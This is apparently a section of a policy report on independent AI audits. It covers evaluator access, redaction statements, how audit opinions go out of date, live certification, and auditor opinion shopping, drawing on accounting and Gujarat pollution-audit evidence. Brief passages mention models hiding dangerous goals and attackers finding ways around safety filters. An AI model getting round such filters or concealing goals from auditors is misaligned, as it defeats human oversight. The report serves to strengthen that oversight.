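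Critics have focused on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

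*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The first results give some reason for doubt. Three weeks after the October announcement, METR had to leave most of its key evidence out of its published assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A company can therefore remove the facts a reader would need to challenge a conclusion, even when it cannot veto the conclusion itself.

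The UK House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with MPs in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

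Byrne's distinction is a good one. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. But the Illinois Act requires the developer to send the attorney general only the redacted copy. Under that rule, Northfield's attorney general could check the auditor's reasoning no better than a member of the public could.

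These arrangements are still private contracts. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### What a redaction statement adds

METR begins its reports with a short statement about redactions. In the assessment of four developers, it said the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In November, METR instead warned readers how much was missing and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

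An assessor's statement that redactions did not matter is informative only if the assessor was free to say that they did. If a contract let METR write only the favourable version, readers would learn nothing from it. METR has published both kinds, so its favourable statements are some evidence that the redactions did not matter.

A company's redactions to the public report rarely change the conclusion of an assessor who has read all the evidence. A truthful statement that redactions did not affect the conclusion can therefore be hard to interpret. Readers need to know whether the remaining evidence would be enough for them to reach the same conclusion. Apollo Research's terms let it explain how redactions affect readers' ability to assess its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an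 essential part of the pilot.

In the November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but could not see it.

The assessor must also decide which redactions are important. METR said it mentioned redactions in the four-company report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which was a subjective judgement. It did not mention redactions that removed several interesting details supporting its main claims. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices helps readers judge them. But an insurer worried about theft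 might care a great deal about a detail that does not affect a conclusion about rogue AI agents.

Describing what is missing helps readers more than a general reassurance, because they can judge how much the missing material might matter. When Sato answered a question about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, he said the redactions covered details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

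Northfield's auditor could write: "Northfield removed eleven passages from this report. Three contain test results that are essential to our opinion on biological weapons, and readers cannot confirm that opinion without them. The other eight do not affect any of our conclusions." The attorney general would then know which passages to ask for.

### When an opinion stops applying

If an opinion correctly states that Northfield tested every model before release in 2028, it will still be true in 2040, but it becomes a worse guide to whether customers should trust Northfield as the company changes. An opinion about a system's safeguards can go out of date much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make parts of an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

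The auditor can start by stating exactly what it examined. For Northfield's chat product, that would include the model version, its filters and standing instructions, the tools it could use, the kinds of customer who had access, and the monitoring. A model that is safe when it can only answer questions may not be safe once it can run code and send email.

The auditor must also define a material change, because developers constantly adjust their products and no auditor could repeat the whole audit each time. The auditor could list the changes that count, such as a new model, a new tool or a weaker filter, but the list would omit changes nobody anticipated. Another option is to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update. Suppose the audited product mishandles 0.1% of dangerous requests, and an update raises this to 1%. If the auditor reruns 300 independent tests and reacts to a single failure,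 it will catch the worse product about 95% of the time, but it will also raise a false alarm about 26% of the time when the failure rate hasn't changed. If it waits for two failures, false alarms fall to about 4%, but it catches the worse product only 80% of the time.

Using both methods makes sense, since a fixed set of tests also misses dangers it was not written to find. With either method, the auditor should compare each update with the version it audited, not with the previous update. Otherwise Northfield could make twenty small changes, none of them material, and end up with a very different product.

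An opinion also needs a time limit, because it can go out of date even if Northfield changes nothing, for example if someone publishes a new way around the filters. If there is a 5% chance each month of an event that undermines the opinion, the chance that the opinion is still sound is 86% after three months and 54% after a year.

When the conditions no longer hold, the auditor has to decide what to downgrade. Suppose Northfield replaces its filter with one the auditor has not tested. The new filter may be better. The auditor is now less sure about the safeguards but has not found anything wrong with them, so it should mark the opinion as out of date and keep the original verdict on the old filter. Changing the verdict to adverse would wrongly suggest that the auditor had found a failure.

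Withdrawal suits opinions that were unsound from the start. Under PCAOB rules, auditors who later discover facts that existed at the date of their report and would have changed it must act to stop people relying on it. If Northfield turned out to have hidden a failed test, its auditor should withdraw the opinion and explain why.

Evaluators can make a similar commitment for smaller changes. In May, after reviewing a draft of Anthropic's corrections, METR (2026) promised another updated review if the final text differed in ways that materially affected its opinions. Readers who had saved the old version would still need a way to learn about the new one, such as a public page showing each opinion's current status.

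### Live certification and quarterly retests

Brundage and colleagues want audits to produce "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. The result would be a kind of live certification, with different checks for things that change at different speeds:

- auditors would examine slower-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals;
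- a major release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review;
- automated tools would continuously watch for changes in the public service's behaviour and settings.

In Northfield's case, an automated tool might detect one night that the chat product had begun answering requests it used to refuse. The finding on the product's safeguards would lapse the next morning, but the finding on access to the model weights would stay in force.

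Automatic expiry only works if the auditor learns about the change. The auditor can test a public product with outside tools, but for an internal model it would probably depend on Northfield's records or staff. Northfield might be slow to report a change that would make it lose its clean opinion. It might also delay a useful security fix for the same reason, so the scheme should allow urgent fixes immediately and require testing afterwards. Too many false alarms would also be harmful, because customers would learn to ignore a status that changed every week.

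The quarterly retests in the AIUC-1 standard are a simpler version of live certification. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test is certain to catch it, the fault lasts an average of six weeks under quarterly testing, compared with six months under annual testing. If each quarterly test independently has a 50% chance of catching it, the average rises to four and a half months. Repeating the tests does not help with types of fault they never cover.

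A company can also pass every retest but have problems between tests. If Northfield passed on 1 April, switched off a filter from 10 May to 20 June to speed up its service, and passed again on 1 July, neither test would show that the filter had been off.

The new pairing of AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination could help here. According to The State of AI, a SOC 2 report gives its scope, the period it covers, the accountant's procedures and any exceptions found. An accountant who checked Northfield's change records for the whole period could find the six weeks without a filter that both retests missed. The retests could reveal that a filter had stopped working against new attacks even though staff had followed every procedure.

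That only works if the SOC 2 examination covers the filter. An accountant could examine Northfield's passwords and servers, find no exceptions, and never look at the settings of its AI products. A customer who saw both badges might assume someone had checked the filter all year, when the only evidence about it came from four days of testing.

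## Opinion shopping and pressure on auditors

Northfield chooses and pays its own auditor, and decides each year whether to rehire it. If it expects an unfavourable opinion, it can use that power to seek a more favourable one. Accountants call this opinion shopping. ECGI's *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* notes that American regilators have worried about it since the 1960s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines it as a search for an auditor willing to support the company's proposed accounting.

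### Five routes to a better opinion

| Route | What Northfield does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the auditor | Dismisses a firm that found a serious problem | A new name on the next report |
| Threatening to | Hints that it may hire someone else next year | Nothing, if the auditor gives way |
| Sounding out several | Asks five firms how they would treat an untested release, and hires the most relaxed | One auditor and one report |
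| Choosing the scope | Leaves a risky internal model out of the contract | A clean opinion on a narrower subject |
| Suppressing reports | Commissions private reviews and publishes only the favourable ones | One good report, or none |

A developer can benefit from opinion shopping even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system is deficient, and each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If the errors are independent, a developer that can try five auditors has a 41% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵).

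Readers learn less from a pass when developers can shop for opinions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are deficient, and each auditor passes 95% of sound systems and 10% of deficient ones. If every developer gets one audit, about 1.2% of the systems that pass are deficient (10 ÷ 865). If every developer can try up to five auditors and publish only a pass, nearly all the sound systems pass, but so do 41 deficient ones, and the deficient share of passing systems rises to 4.4%.

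The 41% figure depends on the auditors making different mistakes. If all five use the same faulty test, they will all pass the system or all fail it, and the chance stays at 10%. Agreed test methods would therefore make opinion shopping less useful, but they would also make a shared error harder to find.

Five audits at the lowest AI Assurance Level would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford. But Northfield wouldn't need to pay for five audits if it could learn most of what it wanted from five introductory meetings.

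### How researchers detect shopping

When a company dismisses its auditor, nobody can observe the opinion the old auditor would have written, so early researchers compared the last opinion before a change with the first one after it. In a random sample of companies registered with the SEC, Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies changed auditors more often after qualified opinions. But these companies did not systematically move to audit firms that gave fewer qualified opinions, and they did not seem to get more clean opinions afterwards. Krishnan (1994) and other American researchers also found that new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than their predecessors' last ones, and took this as evidence that shopping was futile.

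That comparison can mislead. Suppose 100 companies with clean opinions run into financial trouble and all change auditors. Their old auditors would have issued warnings to 60 of them, but the new auditors warn only 40, so the change results in 20 fewer warnings. Yet changing auditors appears to have made the companies' opinions worse, because the number of warnings has risen from none to 40.

In a study published in 2000, Clive Lennox used data on British companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed. He estimated how likely each company would have been to get an unfavourable opinion had it made the opposite choice about keeping its auditor. Companies tended to make the choice that offered the better opinion. The evidence of opinion shopping disappeared when he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, as the American researchers had done.

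Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998. His data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. He first estimated how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it had changed auditors. For each company, he then calculated

gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion from the old auditor − chance from a new one

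Companies that stood to gain more from switching auditors were significantly more likely to dismiss them. Lennox attributed 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. The switch lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in those cases and raised it by 1.7 points in the other 686. The average reduction across all 828 dismissals was therefore less than two points, which helps explain why earlier researchers had missed opinion shopping.

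Other details fit the interpretation. The dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping came on average 49 days before the financial year ended, compared with 105 days for the rest. A company that waits has a better idea of what its auditor will conclude, and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. Audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, approved 38% of the dismissals classed as shopping and 65% of the others. Independent directors were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved of shopping. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them.

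The 17% is still an estimate of who stood to gain, and it doesn't prove motive. Lennox classed a dismissal as shopping whenever his model predicted a better opinion from a new auditor, so a company that only wanted a lower fee could be counted too. He got similar results after dropping the 163 companies that had given a reason for the dismissal, but companies that shop have little incentive to say so. The method also cannot detect a threat of dismissal that worked, because the company keeps its auditor and the softened opinion looks like the auditor's own view.

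Researchers have since used the method elsewhere. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) found that American companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where auditors competed hard for clients. Those opinions are more like AI audits than opinions on accounts are, because they concern whether a company's safeguards work. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm. Earlier research had found that changing partners worked in China.

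Companies can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports that an estimated 57% of financially distressed American companies shopped in one way or the other. Of those, 16% received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the rest. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*, apparently about the same research, describes a sample of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012 and links shopping to lower audit quality and more reporting failures. The 57% probably includes many companies that kept a familiar auditor without considering what opinion it would give.

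A company can get a better opinion from a new auditor because the new auditor judges it more accurately. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes companies that got better going-concern opinions after moving to a different office of the same audit firm. The researchers concluded that these companies mostly wanted larger offices with relevant expertise, which could judge their prospects more accurately. Northfield might have a similarly good reason to replace an accountant who doesn't understand model evaluations. But new auditors can also be more lenient only because they know less about the company. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that replacing an established auditor made reports on British companies less accurate, and warned that compulsory rotation could do the same.

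### Credit ratings

Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and they can ask several agencies for a rating before deciding which to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in a theoretical model that this choice alone can inflate published ratings, even if every agency's rating is honest and unbiased. The effect grows with the complexity of the asset, because agencies disagree more about complex assets, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from.

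The same would happen with AI safety scores. If three honest auditors each measure a system's true score with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the highest of the three will average about six points above the true score. If the standard deviation is one point, the gap will average less than one point. Frontier models are among the hardest products to assess, so honest auditors will probably disagree a lot. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more competition makes the bias worse by giving the issuer more ratings to choose from.

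*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models rating agencies that may inflate ratings to win business. Agencies in the model do this more when many investors take ratings at face value, or when the agencies expect little damage to their reputation if caught. Both conditions are more likely in a boom. Two competing agencies can also serve investors worse than a monopoly, because an issuer can shop between them. This differs from Lizzeri's finding that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, partly because Lizzeri's certifiers do not lie. Bolton and colleagues conclude that conflicts of interest would fall substantially if rules required both that the issuer pay before it learns the rating and that every rating an agency produces be made public.

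There is some direct evidence that business pressure affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams within one agency judged the same collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of loans and bonds). According to the summary in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

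### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment, which offers the best evidence on whether changing how auditors are hired and paid makes them more truthful. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. To prevent collusion, the state could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below what it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

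In 2009 and 2010 the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They chose about half at random and made four changes for that group:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
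- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. The table shows how many airborne-particle readings fell just under the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

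| | In auditors' reports | In repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

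Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. A register that only checks auditors' qualifications, as California's might, could leave most of this problem in place.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The fall was concentrated in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is consistent with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of it. Capping the most extreme readings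 reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time. The changes also support each other. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor the factory could replace would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

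AI auditors could copy the system most easily for claims that a second team can measure. That team could recount Northfield's missing sign-offs or rerun its refusal tests, just as an engineer can return to a chimney ten days later with the same instrument. Nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model hides dangerous goals. If auditors earned bonuses for agreeing with a second team on such a question, they might just learn to guess that team's answer.

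### X's change of auditor

The clearest case under the Digital Services Act is X, which replaced FTI Consulting with BDO after FTI reached negative conclusions on systemic risk. According to Albert, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors among the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025.

BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating, including those on systemic risk. In its audit implementation report, X (2025) quotes BDO's explanation that it lacked the documents behind the Commission's case, and stresses that this was beyond X's control. X adds that BDO's overall conclusion would have been "positive with comments" without those ten provisions. The report names BDO as the auditor but doesn't mention FTI or explain the change of auditor.

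Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. The inference is plausible because BDO belongs to the industry group that had advised auditors to withhold judgement. X could have predicted roughly what each firm would write, and it chose the firm likely to be less critical.

That shows that X had an opportunity and benefited from the change, but not why it changed auditors. X might have wanted a lower fee or a larger firm, or FTI might not have wanted the work. The law allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it. AliExpress also changed auditors, although its first auditor had given no conclusion on systemic risk that AliExpress might have wanted to escape. X also did not get a clean result on the ten provisions, because BDO gave no conclusion on them. The public record of the change cannot settle the question, though emails between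 X and the two firms might.

Readers lost information whatever the motive. FTI had criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while limiting how many people see them. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted X to consider whether it also created risks. BDO's report gave no view on whether X had since done so.

### How grades change the incentive to press

A developer just below a grade boundary has the most to gain from pressing its auditor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat put most of their false readings just under the legal limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Restaurant hygiene scores in San Diego similarly bunch at 90, the lowest score that earns an A.

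Adding grades changes how many developers have a reason to pressure their auditors, and how strong that reason is. Suppose developers' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an auditor can add up to two points without anyone noticing. With a single pass mark worth $90 million to a developer, about 2% of developers fall just short of it. With three boundaries worth $30 million each, about 6% fall just short of one, but each has a third as much to gain. Extra grades therefore reduce the number of wrong results if auditors give way only under extreme pressure, but increase it if they give way easily.

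An intermediate grade also gives the auditor and the audited company a possible compromise. If Northfield's auditor thinks the untested release deserves an adverse opinion, Northfield can propose a qualified one instead. But removing the qualified opinion could be worse, because an auditor who has to choose between a clean opinion and an adverse one may give the clean one despite a serious but contained fault. It would be better to define in advance which failures require an adverse opinion, so that there is less to negotiate.

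Repairs before publication are harder to judge. If an auditor finds a bypass in March, Northfield closes it in April and the report comes out in May, the public is safer and Northfield has done what it should. But a developer can also promise a fix in exchange for the auditor leaving the finding out. The developer may also correct its report without changing its system, as Anthropic did during METR's 2025 review, which improves the report's argument but doesn't make the model safer.

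The auditor can allow Northfield to repair a problem and report both the problem and the repair. The opinion on Northfield's safeguards at the end of the year could then be clean, while the opinion on whether it kept its promises throughout the year would still include the failure. Northfield would have less to gain from delaying the report until it had fixed every problem.

### Remedies for AI audits

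Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but Northfield could still reward a favourable opinion by renewing the contract. Suppose Northfield's business would bring an auditor $1.5 million in profit over the next five years, and an adverse opinion would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. That opinion would cost the auditor an expected $600,000. A multi-year contract that Northfield could end early only for reasons a regulator accepts would weaken the threat until renewal approached. A single long term without renewal would weaken it further.

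Disclosing a change of auditor costs little, and American companies already do it. They must promptly tell the SEC when they change auditors, and report any disagreements with the old auditor and any modified opinions from the previous two years. The outgoing auditor also notifies the SEC, so a company cannot easily keep the change quiet. Lennox found evidence of opinion shopping under these rules, so disclosure evidently doesn't stop it. It may still deter some companies, since share prices have tended to fall when companies disclose a disagreement. An AI developer should have to publish its reasons for changing auditors, and the old auditor should be free to respond. The developer should also have to disclose a change of lead auditor within the same firm, because a new name in the signature line may otherwise be the only sign of it.

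Registration would help most against sounding out and suppression. Before work starts, the auditor would file its name, the scope, the criteria and the expected completion date with a regulator. It would later file the result, or explain why the engagement ended without one. In the earlier example with five auditors, a reader who saw the four failures as well as the final pass could be more than 99.9% sure that the system was deficient.

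The register would miss some opinion shopping. Northfield could describe a first audit as consulting, or informally ask a firm how it usually treats late test reports. A regulator could require auditors to register any review that tests a developer against the same criteria, and to record any pre-hiring discussion of the likely conclusion. A rule that is too broad would discourage developers from asking outsiders to look for weaknesses, so it might be wise to publish only that a private review took place and give the findings to the regulator in confidence.

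Assigning auditors would do more than rotating them, because Northfield could no longer choose a lenient one. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because each factory still chose its next auditor. Lennox's British findings suggest that rotation also loses the outgoing auditor's knowledge, and a new AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. A regulator could assign an auditor for perhaps four years and have a second team recheck a random sample of claims each year.

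Pooled payment fits well with assignment. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, which would pay the auditors at rates that cover thorough work. If the rates were too low, auditors would have to cut corners, as they apparently did in Gujarat. The fund's managers would also need protection from pressure, since a developer that cannot influence its auditor might lobby the managers for a smaller budget or a narrower scope. A levy would not remove the more personal dependence of auditors who need a company's goodwill to get information.

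All of this is harder when there are few qualified auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited several hundred factories, so losing one client rarely threatened a firm. If three firms audit six frontier developers, each has two clients on average and could lose half its income by offending one of them. There would also be few firms to assign at random. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a firm that has just finished consulting for Northfield should not audit Northfield.

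A small pool of auditors does make repeated shopping harder. With two auditors to try, the deficient system's chance of at least one pass is 19% instead of 41%, and an auditor that Northfield can't easily replace can more easily refuse its demands. New firms will probably enter the market once audits become compulsory. That will make assignment more practical, but Newton and colleagues' findings suggest that it could also increase shopping if developers keep the right to choose. Regulators could start with registration, disclosure and fixed terms, which need no extra auditors, and assign auditors once there are enough.
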